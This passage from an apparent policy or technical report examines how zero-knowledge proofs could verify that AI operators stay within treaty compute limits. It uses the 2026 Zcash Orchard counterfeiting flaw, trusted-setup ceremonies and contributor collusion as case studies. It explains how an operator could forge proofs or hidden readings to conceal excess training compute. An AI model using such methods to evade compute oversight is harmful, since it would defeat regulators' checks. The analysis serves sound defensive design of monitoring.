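The people who found the Zcash flaw wanted to fix it, because their company depended on the currency keeping its value. An operator that discovered such a flaw would have an incentive to hide it, because it could then exceed the limit every quarter and file altered proofs. Its engineers might still want to report it, so whistleblower protection and a reward for reporting soundness flaws would help more than an unenforceable duty to disclose.

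A regulator might have legitimate reasons to stay silent about a flaw like this. Disclosure could teach operators how to cheat before a fix was ready, and it could cast doubt on every past filing. If reports were due at the end of each calendar quarter, three rounds of filings would have fallen within the 241 days between Zcash's discovery and its fix. Courts and other states would have kept relying on proofs that the regulator knew could be forged.

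Under a treaty, a state that found such a flaw could also benefit from keeping it secret. Each state is likely to file proofs for its own fleets and check its rivals' proofs, so it could forge its own totals and distrust its rivals' filings without explaining why. Warning some parties before others, as Zcash's developers did, would be especially dangerous. The developers ranked projects by the money at risk, but a state would probably tell its allies first, and those allies could then deceive everyone else.

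Keeping the flaw secret made more sense for a currency than it would for compute reporting. Zcash's proofs could release money at any time, so an early announcement would have forced the company either to leave the system open to attack or to halt hidden payments. A regulator that receives a filing every three months can stop accepting the affected proofs the day it learns of a flaw, and may have weeks before the next deadline. The treaty could require any party that learns of a soundness flaw to tell all the others at the same time. It could also name a backup proof system in advance, preferably a transparent one, so operators would not have to wait for another ceremony.

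## The Zcash Orchard flaw of 2026 and how forgery is contained

A transparent backup system can fail too. Orchard, the pool for hidden payments that Zcash opened on 31 May 2022, uses the original Halo 2, so it never had a ceremony or a trapdoor. But its circuit lacked one equality constraint, so for four years anyone who noticed could have created unlimited, undetectable counterfeit coins inside the pool. The security researcher Taylor Hornby found the flaw on 29 May 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model that Anthropic had released the day before.

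Shielded Labs, a nonprofit that funds Zcash development, had hired Hornby in April to look for such flaws. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, report that Hornby wrote a complete exploit and ran it on a private test network, where it produced counterfeit coins without limit. NCC Group had reviewed Orchard's design and code in 2021, before the launch, according to Fernick's *Public Report* (2021). BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) reports that audits with older AI models had also missed the flaw. In the audit that found it, Hornby built the framework and chose the target, and the model checked individual constraints.

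### The missing equality

A coin in Orchard is a note, a private record locked to an address. To spend a note, its owner publishes a nullifier, a number computed from the note and a private key. The network rejects any nullifier that has already been published, so nobody can spend a note twice if it has only one valid nullifier. The circuit is supposed to guarantee that each note has only one by tying the spender's keys to the address. It requires a key k, derived from the same keys as the nullifier, to satisfy A = kg, where A and g are two points that belong to the address.

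The circuit computes kg in stages, by repeated doubling and adding. The middle stage used its own copy of g. The circuit required that copy to stay the same throughout the stage, but never required it to equal g. A forger could therefore replace the copy with another point B and make the circuit compute ag + bB, where b is the part of k that the middle stage handles and a is the rest.

For example, write each point as its hidden number and let g be 5. The true key is 9, so A is 45. The forger uses the key 13, which splits into a = 3 and b = 10.

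| | True key | Wrong key | Wrong key, substituted point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Point in the middle stage | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Result | 45 | 3 × 5 + 10 × 5 = 65 | 3 × 5 + 10 × 3 = 45 |
| Matches the address | Yes | No | Yes |

To find B, the forger subtracts ag from A and divides by b, which requires no secret. Every wrong key gives a different nullifier, so the forger can spend the same note repeatedly. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), somebody who knew the contents of another person's note, perhaps from a stolen viewing key, could also have used the flaw to spend it.

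In a small programming error, the code called a function that only writes a private value into the circuit, instead of one that also adds an equation linking the value to its source. Ordinary tests passed because honest software always wrote the correct point. The fix links the copy to g in the first row of the stage, and the existing constraint extends that link to the remaining rows.

The same mistake would break the fleet circuit for the 10,000 accelerators. Checking a counter's signature usually involves multiplying the counter's public key by a number. If the circuit multiplied a copy of the key without checking that it matched the original, the operator could invent all 10,000 readings and, for each one, calculate a point to use as the copy so that the signature check passed.

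### The emergency repair

Engineers at the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL) confirmed the flaw within hours. *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* explains that a direct patch would have shown attackers where to look, so the engineers first released a rule that rejected every Orchard transaction. The first attempt to activate it, on the evening of 1 June, failed because of coordination problems. A second patch worked about two hours later. Orchard then stayed disabled for about a day, until a further upgrade installed the corrected circuit.

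Sources date these steps differently, mainly because they use different time zones. The times below follow the advisory.

| Step | US Mountain time | New York | UTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornby reports the flaw | 29 May, 23:53 | 30 May, 01:53 | 30 May, 05:53 |
| Network disables Orchard | 1 June, about 21:30 | 1 June, about 23:30 | 2 June, about 03:30 |
| Corrected circuit takes effect | 2 June, 22:05 | 3 June, 00:05 | 3 June, 04:05 |

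Wilcox and colleagues date the fix to 1 June in one passage and 2 June in another. Both dates are right in Mountain time if 1 June refers to disabling Orchard and 2 June to the full repair. On 4 June they publicly disclosed the risk of counterfeiting, and the price of ZEC, Zcash's coin, fell by more than 40%.

The repair was faster because Orchard has no trusted setup. As soon as the engineers had corrected the circuit, they could derive a new verification key from public information. With Groth16, they would have needed contributors for a new second phase of the setup before payments could resume.

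### Comparison with the 2018 flaw

| | Found in 2018 | Found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof system | BCTV14, with a six-contributor ceremony | Halo 2, with no ceremony |
| Cause | The setup published elements that should have stayed hidden | The circuit lacked an equality constraint |
| Who could forge | Anyone with the ceremony transcript | Anyone who understood the public code |
| What a forger needed | An honest proof to alter | A note to spend and modified software |
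| Time in use | About two years | Four years |
| From report to repair | 241 days | About three days to disable Orchard, four to repair it |
| Users' privacy | Intact | Intact |
| Could anyone rule out past abuse? | No | No |

Wilcox and colleagues think earlier abuse was unlikely because leading cryptographers had missed the flaw for years, and Hornby found it a day after the model's release, which left attackers with the same model only a few days. This is plausible for ordinary thieves, but less so for anyone who already had comparable tools. In compute reporting, the operator may itself be an AI developer with unreleased models that can find flaws no auditor's model can. A regulator should at least repeat its audits whenever a stronger model becomes available.

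Removing the trusted setup removes the trapdoor, the need to trust contributors, and the chance of a faulty or unfinished ceremony, but it does not make the circuit correct. The Orchard flaw is no argument for a trusted setup, because the same equations would have been just as easy to cheat under Groth16 or a KZG-based system. Every proof system shows only that some values satisfy the equations it was given.

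A system can also fail when its setup and circuit are both correct. In *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK*, Sheoran and Wik found such a flaw in Dusk, another privacy blockchain. Its verifier used four numbers supplied by the prover without checking them against the verification key, so a forger could solve for one that made a false proof pass. They reported the flaw on 13 February 2026, and Dusk's developers committed a fix the next day.

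Simpler circuits make such mistakes less likely. Blockstream's *What the Zcash Orchard Bug Reveals About Verifiable Supply* concedes that Liquid, a network using Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs, carries the same kind of risk as Zcash. But it argues that a flaw is less likely to go unnoticed for four years in Liquid's smaller codebase. Blockstream has a commercial interest in Liquid, but the argument is sound and supports the simpler fleet design, in which the regulator checks the counters' signatures outside the proof.

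### The turnstile

Zcash limits the damage from counterfeiting with a turnstile, an accounting rule for each pool. The amounts that enter and leave a pool are public, so every node can keep a running balance. The network rejects any withdrawal that would take the balance below zero. If users deposit 100 coins and a forger creates another 50 inside the pool, the notes total 150 coins, but only 100 can leave.

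A forger could create any number of coins inside Orchard but could withdraw no more than Orchard's public balance. This explains why Wilcox and colleagues wrote of unlimited counterfeiting, while the GitHub Advisory Database ruled out unlimited inflation of the total supply.

The turnstile does not protect individual holders. If the forger withdraws 50 coins first, the honest users can recover only 50 of their 100. As Galaxy Research points out, whoever withdraws last bears any shortfall. Theft of an existing note does not change the pool's balance, so the turnstile cannot detect it.

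Counterfeiting may also go undetected for years. BlockSec points out that an attacker could withdraw small amounts without reaching the limit, and the shortfall would show only when honest users tried to withdraw more than the pool still held. While a pool remains open, new deposits can keep covering the shortfall.

Zcash therefore closed Orchard to new deposits and opened a replacement pool, Ironwood, on 28 July 2026. Ironwood has its own balance, record of notes and list of nullifiers. Users can withdraw from Orchard or split a note to make change, but they cannot pay each other within it. Orchard held about 3.66 million ZEC at the changeover, worth roughly $1.7 billion, and about 3.29 million remained two days later. The risk of a shortfall gave holders a reason to leave early, but some had reason to wait because a pool with few users hides each of them less well.

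The turnstile can cap the supply of ZEC from now on, but it will probably never show whether anyone used the flaw before June 2026. Galaxy Research argued that if Orchard emptied without the turnstile detecting an excess, this would prove that nobody had used it. But honest withdrawals alone cannot empty the pool if some owners have permanently lost their keys, as ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* expects. A counterfeiter could then withdraw fake coins in place of the lost ones without leaving any active user short.

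### What the Lean proof covers

Ironwood reuses Halo 2 and the corrected Orchard circuit with minor changes, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). Its developers also relied on formal verification, in which a program such as Lean checks a mathematical proof about a circuit. Unlike tests, which try particular inputs, a formal proof covers every set of values a dishonest prover could choose.

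In a one-week audit that began on 8 June, zkSecurity (2026) produced a Lean proof for the whole circuit that validates Orchard payments, including its subcircuits. The proof establishes soundness, meaning that any values that satisfy the circuit's equations describe a payment that Zcash's specification allows, and completeness, meaning that every allowed payment has values that satisfy the equations. It assumes one mathematical fact, the number of points on the elliptic curve.

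The proof had two larger limitations. The auditors had translated the circuit from Rust by hand, with help from AI, and no program checked that the translation matched the original. Also, no human had written or reviewed some of the specifications for the smaller circuits. For example, one of Orchard's hash components is unsound for empty messages, but the AI-written translation accepted only non-empty ones, so the Lean version lacked the fault. This did not endanger payments, because Orchard never hashes an empty message. zkSecurity was confident that its process would have exposed any flaw in the full circuit, and was working to remove both limitations.

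A formal proof can miss a flaw in deployed code if what it proves does not match that code. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, which appears to cover an earlier project, describes a Lean theorem that multiplying a point by doubling and adding gives the correct result. The Orchard flaw was in this same operation, but the theorem did not establish that the deployed circuit forced a prover to perform it on the right point. Axiom, which develops zero-knowledge software, instead uses a program to extract the equations from production code. Lean can then check the proof without human experts, but people still have to review the extraction method and the specification.

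No circuit proof could establish Zcash co-founder Sean Bowe's claim, quoted in The Block, that the collaboration had eliminated "all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs" from Ironwood. The June proof would not have exposed a verifier flaw like Dusk's, and Ironwood's soundness still depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute and on a hash function behaving like a random one.

Formal verification would work just as well for the fleet circuit, but the parties would have to review the specification carefully. If it omitted the requirement that each reading come from a different counter, the operator could count its least busy chip 10,000 times, and the circuit would still pass verification in Lean. The parties would also have to verify any components they reused. A fleet circuit might well use SHA-256 to compute the commitment C, and zkSecurity warns that Halo 2's SHA-256 circuits,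 which Orchard does not use, have serious soundness faults.

### Outside bounds on compute

The turnstile has no direct equivalent in compute reporting. Every genuine coin in a pool came from a public deposit or from another pool, but a chip's operations have no earlier deposit to count. The regulator therefore has no balance to compare with the reported total, so it needs a bound from evidence outside the proof.

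| Remedy | What it catches or limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Limits a hidden excess to what the listed chips could perform | Unlisted chips, and how hard the listed ones worked |
| Energy records | Chips that ran much harder than the limit allows | Work in faster number formats, and power use disguised as permitted work |
| Network records | Large training runs across many machines | Work inside a single machine |
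| New proofs of old totals | Reports forged through a trapdoor, a circuit flaw or a verifier flaw | False readings, missing chips, and flaws in the replacement system |

An inventory is enough to show that a small fleet stayed within the limit. About 4,100 A100s running at full speed would take a whole quarter to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a smaller fleet could not exceed that limit even if its proof were forged. The 10,000-chip fleet could perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a quarter, so a forged report could hide an excess of up to 1.4 × 10²⁵.

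Energy records could narrow that range. Suppose the fleet performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and the operator forged a proof that it had stayed within 10²⁵. The excess is about 21% of the fleet's capacity. Kimpson and colleagues' disguised schedule hid at least 41%, so a power meter might not reveal the excess. Their 5.9% bound would expose it, but that bound requires the regulator to re-run the declared work, which would reveal much of what the zero-knowledge proof was meant to keep secret.

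Network records do not count operations, so the regulator would have to estimate the total from the traffic and the design of the model.

Zcash's network automatically blocks a withdrawal that exceeds the pool's balance, while a suspicious energy record only gives a regulator grounds to inspect the site or ask a court to order the operator to open C.

### Proving old quarters again

Zcash's users are anonymous, so its developers could not ask them to prove their old payments again. A regulator knows who filed each report. If operators have kept their readings, signatures and random numbers, the regulator can demand new proofs for the old commitments, under new parameters or a corrected circuit.

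A flaw that lasted as long as Orchard's would affect 16 quarterly reports per operator. By the earlier estimate, a desktop computer would take one to just over three hours to prove a quarter's signatures, so the operator could redo all 16 proofs in about two days. If the original report relied on invented readings, the operator would have no valid signatures for them and could not produce the new proof.

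That test fails if the operator can obtain the signatures later. In the fleet example, C covers the readings but not their signatures. An operator could commit to invented readings, forge the first proof, and extract the counters' signing keys before the regulator asked for a second one. The parties can prevent this by including the signatures in C, so that the operator has to commit to them when it files.

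The operator might also claim that it had lost the records. If the regulator accepted this excuse, forgers would use it, so the rules should treat a report with missing records as unproven and require an inspection. Each year, the regulator could ask for a new proof of one randomly chosen old quarter, which would expose lost records early, while other evidence might still be available.

Keeping the records creates a risk for an honest operator. A quarter's readings and signatures, at 64 bytes per signature, take up less than a megabyte, so they are easy to store and easy to steal. A leak would reveal how hard every chip had worked. It would be worse if it included the random number behind C, because the thief could then show anyone that the stolen readings match the published commitment. The operator can encrypt the records, keep them offline and divide the decryption key among several employees,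 but a court may still order it to hand over the records.

A dishonest regulator could also invent a flaw to extract information. The operator should therefore run the full well-formedness check on any new SRS before using it on old readings. The agreement should require the new proof to cover the same commitment, period and limit as the original, because each new limit would reveal more about the total.

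The agreement also needs a date after which the operator may delete its records. A short retention period reduces the damage from theft, but it leaves older reports without a remedy. With a three-year period, the operator could have deleted the first year's records before anyone found a flaw that had lasted four years.

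## Who should take part in the ceremony

Proving old quarters again under a new SRS helps only if the regulator can trust the people who made the new SRS. Anyone from the operator to the general public could contribute, and the choice of contributors determines who can rely on the proofs.

### One party alone

An operator that generates the SRS alone knows the trapdoor and can forge a proof of any total. This is suitable only for software tests, and even then the test parameters might end up in real use. An attacker could drain Veil Cash because its verifier still used the software's initial key.

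A regulator that makes the SRS alone doesn't have to trust anyone else, and the well-formedness check protects the operator's secrecy. If a national agency uses the proofs only to decide which companies to inspect, this is probably the simplest sound arrangement.

Outside the agency the proofs carry little weight, because a regulator that holds the trapdoor could abuse it in several ways:

- It could certify false totals for a favoured company or its own state's fleet, so a treaty partner should give the proof no more weight than a signed letter from the regulator.
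- It could file a second report in an honest operator's name, with a commitment to invented readings. The operator could not open that commitment, so it would appear to be hiding its records. Requiring operators to sign their filings prevents this.
- With a KZG string, which works for any circuit, it could "prove" that an operator's real commitment contains a total above T. A court should ignore such a proof from anyone who might hold the trapdoor.

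A corrupt official could also sell the trapdoor, a single number of about 32 bytes, short enough to copy onto paper. The regulator never needs the trapdoor to check proofs, so it should destroy the trapdoor. Several of its offices could also each contribute a share on a separate machine, so that a buyer would have to corrupt all of them. This protects the regulator from its own staff, but outsiders still have to trust the regulator as a whole.

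### The regulator and the operators together

If the regulator and the operator both contribute, neither can forge a proof alone. The regulator keeps the protection it had before. The operator's secrecy doesn't improve, but the regulator can no longer file proofs in the operator's name or secretly help a competitor. A court hearing a dispute between them has good reason to believe the proofs, because the two would have had to cooperate to forge them. In a country with 100 operators, all of them could contribute to one string along with the regulator.

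This reasoning fails if the two sides want the same thing, as in Cankaya's worst case, where a government colludes with its companies. To a rival state, a reference string made by one country's regulator and operators effectively has a single contributor.

### Chip makers and international bodies

Including the company that made the accelerators would create a new risk, even though the regulator already relies on its counters. A dishonest counter affects only the company's own chips, which inspectors can take apart. With the trapdoor, the company could forge totals for any fleet, including one built from a competitor's chips, without touching the hardware. The company also earns its money from the operators. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

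The parties could instead generate the secret inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor designed to hide data even from the machine's owner. They would still have to trust a chip maker, and Wang and colleagues point out that researchers have broken real enclaves.

An international inspectorate would be more useful as one of many contributors, and as the record keeper, than as the sole participant. It has no fleet of its own to hide, and it could employ specialists that smaller states lack. But its staff would come from member states, its computers would sit in a host country, and intelligence services would know where to look for the trapdoor.

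### Treaty states and the public

If every member state contributes, forging a proof requires every member's share. Each member can then rely on its own share, however little it trusts the others. Courts, non-members and the public still have to believe that the members did not all collude. That belief is reasonable when the members include rivals, but less so if they have a common interest, such as hiding military computing from their citizens.

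An open ceremony also lets outsiders contribute. Pruden and Matlala (2021) recommend unrelated contributors because they are less likely to collude. Dishonest contributors cannot weaken a correctly checked string. But contributors are hard to identify, so a government cannot confirm that any particular stranger was honest, or even that two strangers were different people. The Ethereum Foundation found that many of the 141,416 contributions to its ceremony came from linked addresses under one party's control.

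| Contributors | Who could forge a total | Who can rely on the proofs without trusting anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The operator | Only the operator, which has no use for them |
| Regulator | The regulator | The regulator |
| Regulator and operator | The two together | Both |
| Chip maker | The chip maker | The chip maker |
| International body | The body, or a thief inside it | The body |
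| All treaty states | All of them together | Every treaty state |
| Open ceremony | All contributors together | Everyone who contributed |

### A share for every relying party

In every row of the table, the contributors are the only ones who don't have to trust anyone else. This suggests that every relying party should contribute. A party can ignore what the other contributors did if it chose its share at random, kept it secret, destroyed it and confirmed that the final string includes it. It still depends on the proof system, the circuit and the software being sound.

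The rule is hard to apply to courts because a case may arise years after the ceremony. A country's judiciary could appoint an expert to contribute on its behalf. More often, a court would have to judge whether the contributors had opposing interests.

States that join later can contribute too, although with Groth16 this may require a new second phase for every circuit. Their contributions protect only proofs made afterward, so they may want operators to prove important old totals again.

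A state might also refuse to contribute so that it could later dismiss an unwelcome proof, or contribute and then claim that someone had hacked its machine. Cankaya describes a similar problem with monitoring hardware, where a malfunction can look like cheating, and recommends agreeing on an investigation procedure in advance. If a state disputed a KZG string, it could add a fresh share, and the operators could then prove the totals again. This would remove the state's excuse without anyone having to establish whether the hack happened.

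### Members that cannot secure their machines

Cankaya holds that a state should distrust any digital device it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. Few states make their own processors, so most treaty members' machines would fail this test. A compromised machine doesn't endanger members whose own shares are safe, but it gives its owner false confidence.

Such a state could make several contributions in a row, using machines from different suppliers. It would be protected if the share from any one machine stayed secret. It could also choose each share by rolling a die 100 times, which gives about 258 bits of randomness and avoids relying on the machine's random number generator.

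The machine could still discard the dice rolls and substitute a share that its maker knows. In the Groth16 ceremony that *Snarky Ceremonies* analyses, the share is the only randomness in a contribution, so the state could enter the same rolls on two machines from different suppliers and compare the results. They would differ if only one machine had substituted a share. Both machines would have held the state's share, so the state should keep them offline and destroy them afterward.

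A state without the expertise for this could ask an ally or a university to contribute on its behalf. It could also rely on the hostility between two larger powers, since they would have to cooperate to forge a proof. That protection is weakest if both powers want to exceed the limit and only the smaller states object.

### Four public ceremonies

The main public ceremonies show how many people can contribute and how much work each person has to do. Zcash held one in two phases for its Sapling upgrade. The perpetual powers of tau, an open-ended ceremony for the first phase of Groth16's setup, began in 2019. Aztec, a company building a private payment network, ran Ignition, and Ethereum ran a KZG ceremony to support cheaper data storage. The sizes and times in the table are from Wang and colleagues, who surveyed more than 40 ceremonies.

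| | Zcash Sapling | Perpetual powers of tau | Aztec Ignition | Ethereum KZG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Nov 2017–Apr 2018, then May–Aug 2018 | Since 2019 | 25 Oct 2019–2 Jan 2020 | 13 Jan–8 Aug 2023 |
| Contributions | 87, then 91 | 80 when surveyed | 176 | 141,416 |
| Data per contribution | 1.1 GB, then 741 MB | 97 GB | 5.71 GB | 7.21 MB |
| Time per contribution | 2.5 hours, then 40 minutes | 24 hours | 3.3 hours | 3 minutes |
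| Curve | BLS12-381 | BN254 | BN254 | BLS12-381 |
| Full transcript still public | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Short strings attract more contributors because people take turns and each must process the whole string. Ethereum's ceremony lasted 208 days and averaged one contribution about every two minutes. By contrast, the cryptocurrency exchange DeGate asked each contributor to process 370 GB over 14 hours, and only five people did. Aztec planned 30 days for its Ignition ceremony, but it took 69.

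Precautions also varied. Electric Coin Company reports that many Sapling contributors destroyed their hardware. Two of them, Andrew Miller and Ryan Pierce, took radioactive material up in a plane to seed their random number generator. Another, Filippo Valsorda, wrote a separate version of the software in Go. Aztec let contributors compute on an offline laptop, but contributors who did so still needed a connected computer to keep their place in the queue.

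Ethereum's organisers suspended ordinary contributions for the first half of April 2023 to make time for 14 special ones. According to the Ethereum Foundation, these drew randomness from sources such as a satellite, a chemical explosion and a dice tower. They were valuable mainly because a fault in the ordinary web page would not have affected them.

### Reusing a public string

A compliance regime could start from one of these strings and add its members' shares. Ethereum's string is far too short for the fleet of 10,000 accelerators and was too short even for Axiom's *KZG Trusted Setup*, which instead converts a file from the perpetual powers of tau.

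Ignition is closer to what the fleet needs. Aztec's *Point verification script* gives the length of Ignition's string as 100.8 million points. That is enough for a PLONK circuit of 67 million gates in the version with the fastest prover, but the version with the smallest proofs needs about 200 million points. The perpetual powers of tau would cover both versions, with more than 530 million powers according to *Perpetual Powers of Tau*, Ethereum's page about the ceremony. But both strings use BN254, a curve that cryptographers rate at roughly 100 bits of security. A regime that requires 128 bits needs a string on a stronger curve.

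Once one new honest share is added, the old contributors can't compromise the setup, so gaps in the perpetual ceremony's transcript matter less. *Snarky Ceremonies* notes that a contributor can start its checks at its own contribution. A relying party that did not contribute must also check the earlier record.

Reusing an existing string saves treaty members no computing time if they still contribute to it, because each contributor has to transform every point whether the string is old or new. At Ignition's speed, twenty members would need about 66 hours of computing in either case. They would save time only by not contributing, and they would then have to trust the earlier contributors, who are strangers to them. The earlier contributors' shares do offer some extra protection to members that cannot secure their own machines.

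A system that relies on several strings needs an honest contributor to each one. Linea, a network for processing Ethereum transactions, uses three strings, from Ignition, Aleo and Celo. Its *Trusted setup* counts 106 participants for Aleo and 55 for Celo, while Wang and colleagues list 146 and 111 contributions. One person may have contributed several times, so a regulator should examine the transcript instead of relying on a published total.

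### Why more contributors stop helping

A simple formula shows why the number of contributors matters less than their independence. Suppose that each of N contributors has an independent chance p of being compromised. There is also a chance c of a shared fault that exposes every share or allows forgery some other way. The chance that somebody can forge proofs is

c + (1 − c)pᴺ.

The first term covers the shared fault. The second covers the case where there is no shared fault but every contributor is compromised separately. With p at 50%, which is deliberately pessimistic, the formula gives these results:

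| Contributors | Chance of forgery if c is 5% | Chance of forgery if c is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 13.4% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 141,416 | 5.0% | 1.0% |

If the chance of a shared fault, c, is 5%, adding contributors can never bring the risk below 5%. Going from six contributors to 141,416 lowers the risk by only 1.5 percentage points, whereas reducing c from 5% to 1% lowers it by four points with the same six people. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or c for a real ceremony.

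The formula also supports having each relying party contribute to the ceremony. Suppose a state assumes that all the other contributors are compromised but estimates a 1% chance that its own machine is. Its risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, which is lower than the risk from relying on six strangers who each have a 50% chance of being compromised.

Groth16 is riskier because each of its two phases needs an honest contributor. With six independent contributors in each phase and the same values of p and c, the chance of forgery rises from 6.5% to 7.9%.

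The shared fault could be a mistake in the protocol, like the one that affected all six contributors to Zcash's first ceremony, or a flaw in software they all use. Bottinelli (2020), in *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation*, warns that a flawed random number generator could make the whole ceremony worthless even if everyone was honest. Programs can also fail to erase a share, because a function's variables may remain in memory after it finishes, and some compilers remove the instruction to overwrite variables that won't be used again.

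Separately written programs reduce this risk, but they can still share components. The Ethereum Foundation lists seven command-line programs for its ceremony, written in five languages. Four used the same library, blst, for calculations on the curve, so a fault in blst could have affected all four. Treaty members should compare their libraries, compilers and processors as well as their programs. Even one contributor with entirely different tools protects the string against faults in everyone else's tools, though not against a fault in the protocol.

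### The coordinator

A coordinator usually passes the string from one contributor to the next. PSE's *Perpetual Powers of Tau* describes how that ceremony's coordinator publishes a starting file and turns each contributor's response into the next person's file. The coordinator learns no shares, and Bottinelli notes that anyone can repeat its calculations.

The coordinator's main power is choosing who takes part. A dishonest coordinator could reject every independent applicant and fill the places with accomplices, who could then combine their shares to recover the trapdoor. The transcript would still pass every mathematical check. A rejected applicant would know not to rely on the reference string, but other people might not.

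Ordinary rules can exclude people too. Aztec gave less time to people who registered anonymously by sending a tiny payment than to institutions. To deter spam, the Ethereum Foundation required anyone who signed in with an Ethereum address to have sent a minimum number of transactions before the ceremony began. The minimum started at 3, rose to 128, then gradually fell to 8. The organisers also blocked accounts that logged in too often, but had to clear the block list four times because they had blocked honest contributors.

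Wang and colleagues found no ceremony that met all five of their criteria, which included having no central coordinator. They mention a design that uses a blockchain in place of the coordinator. A treaty with 20 members could use a simpler method. The treaty would name the contributors, the members would draw lots for the order, and each would send its string directly to all the others. Everyone would then compare hashes to confirm that they had received the same string.

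The members also need a rule for contributors that stop responding. Such a contributor cannot block the ceremony permanently, because the others can continue from the last valid string. But a rival's cyberattack might have caused the delay, so the treaty should offer the contributor a second turn before excluding it.

### The last contributor and the random beacon

The last contributor can try many shares and keep the result it likes best. It would need about two attempts to make the string begin with a zero bit, and about a million to choose twenty bits.

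Some ceremonies finish by multiplying in a random beacon, a public value that nobody can predict before a set time. For Sapling, the organisers hashed a Bitcoin block header 2⁴² times with SHA-256, according to Electric Coin Company's *Reinforcing the Security of the Sapling MPC*. At ten million hashes a second, this would take about five days, so a Bitcoin miner who wanted to influence the outcome would have had to decide whether to publish a block long before knowing how it would affect the beacon.

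A beacon can limit the last contributor's influence, but it cannot replace an honest contributor. The beacon's value is public, so contributors who pool their shares can still compute the trapdoor. In the example with numbers modulo 101, suppose that colluding contributors know the trapdoor is 21 and the beacon then produces 5. They multiply the two and get 105, which is 4 modulo 101, so they know the new trapdoor is 4. Wang and colleagues write that a secure beacon keeps the ceremony secure even if all the contributors are malicious, but this is wrong if the contributors pool their shares.

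The original security proof for the two-phase Groth16 ceremony required a beacon. Mary Maller, whom Zcash's developers hired as an auditor, later proved that the Sapling ceremony was secure without one. Her proof assumes the attacker uses only a group's basic operations.

*Snarky Ceremonies*, by Markulf Kohlweiss, Maller and two colleagues, gives a fuller proof for Groth16. It describes a game in which the attacker has a great deal of control:

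1. The attacker starts from any correctly formed string and adds as many contributions as it likes.
2. It can ask an honest party to contribute at any point, and it sees all the intermediate strings.
3. It decides when each phase ends, provided that the phase includes at least one honest contribution.
4. It wins if it produces a proof that the verifier accepts without knowing a valid witness.

The attacker may also bias the final string. Kohlweiss and colleagues prove that any attacker that could win the game could also solve a problem closely related to the discrete logarithm. The proof treats hash outputs as random and assumes that the attacker makes new curve points only by combining ones it has received.

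They also had to strengthen the analysis of the proof that accompanies each contribution, so that it covers an attacker who learns from other people's contributions. Earlier work had shown that a contributor must know its share, but had not considered such an attacker.

The result also applies to past ceremonies that used weak beacons, because a beacon counts as one more dishonest contributor in the proof. Treaty states can therefore leave the beacon out of a Groth16 ceremony. The proof does not cover a maliciously chosen curve, so they have to examine the choice of curve separately.

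### What to archive and check

The coordinator's checks are not enough. Baghery (2025) argues that either every user or all the contributors must check the final string. The designers of the two-phase ceremony expected the coordinator and interested volunteers to check contributions, and estimated that checking one contribution to a string for 2²¹ gates took 55 minutes. At that rate, checking a Groth16 string for the fleet's 20 million equations, rounded up to 2²⁵, would take about 15 hours, which a government or an operator could easily manage.

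Each party has different records to keep and checks to make:

| Party | Archive | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | The strings it received and sent, its software, and evidence of how it made and destroyed its share | That its share is in the final string and that the string is well formed |
| Operator | The final string, the circuit and the keys it derived | That the string is well formed and matches the circuit |
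| Regulator | The full transcript, and the string and keys used for each filing | The whole chain, and the key its verifier loads |
| Relying party that did not contribute | Its own copy of the transcript and the contributors' signed statements | The whole chain, and who the contributors were |

A contributor's evidence can include witness statements and purchase records, but nothing that would help someone recover the share. Aztec's script helps a contributor confirm that the final string includes its share. It uses two pairing equations, one to show that the contribution built on the previous one and the other to show that the next contribution built on it. Contributors can then sign a statement that they made this check. In the Aptos blockchain's Groth16 ceremony, each contributor's software printed a hash that the contributor could later look for in the verified final file.

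Twenty contributions the size of Ignition's would take up about 114 GB, so storage is not a serious obstacle. The full transcript of Ethereum's ceremony is only 242 MB, or about 1.7 KB per contribution, so it cannot contain every intermediate string. The final string and a record of the links between contributions are enough to check a KZG ceremony, but keeping the intermediate strings would let members restart from an earlier point if they had to discard a faulty contribution. Several rival members should each hold a complete copy, so that no single member can erase inconvenient evidence.
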